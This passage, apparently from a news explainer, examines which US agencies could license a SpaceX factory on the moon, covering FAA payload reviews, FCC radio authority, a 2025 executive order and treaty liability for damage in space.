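The license applies only to specific orbits close to the Earth, so if SpaceX left moon-made satellites farther out, as its share-sale filing suggests, the company would need another approval.

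### Who would approve a factory?

The FAA comes closest to having authority over private missions to the moon. Before it licenses a launch, it reviews the cargo for risks to public safety, national security and US treaty obligations. In 2016, after consulting other agencies, it used this review to approve a moon landing by the company Moon Express. The lander never flew, but the case showed that the government could approve a private lunar mission without a new law.

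The FAA could examine each shipload of factory equipment in the same way. But its review happens before launch, while the treaty calls for "continuing supervision", and a factory would keep changing for years after the equipment arrived. US law also defines a launch as one that starts from Earth, so SpaceX apparently wouldn't need an FAA launch license to fire satellites off the moon with an electromagnetic launcher.

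The FCC would license the factory's radio links, but it has no obvious authority over digging or smelting. Its powers are uncertain even over satellites that mainly do computing, according to Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit*. *Bringing Order to Orbit* also describes nearly a decade of attempts in Congress to pass a broader commercial space law. In 2018, the House passed a bill that would have put the Commerce Department in charge of activities no other agency covers, but the Senate didn't pass it.

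In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a way to authorize space activities that existing rules don't clearly cover, which would include a lunar factory. The order also directed officials to speed up launch licensing and look for ways to cut environmental reviews. In October 2025, the FCC proposed replacing its satellite rules with simpler ones meant to speed up decisions. These changes would help SpaceX, but an executive order can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted, so a company that objected to Commerce's conditions might be able to challenge them in court.

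The US government is unlikely to block the factory, since it wants a lunar economy and has been loosening its rules. SpaceX might even prefer a clear approval process to none, because lenders and insurers would want to know that its right to operate was secure. The government also has a financial reason to want an approval process. Under a 1972 treaty, a country can be liable when its companies are at fault for damage their spacecraft cause in space. If a satellite left SpaceX's launcher too slowly and hit a Chinese base, China would send its claim to the US government. Lawyers would then have to argue about whether a satellite built on the moon counts as an object that the US launched.
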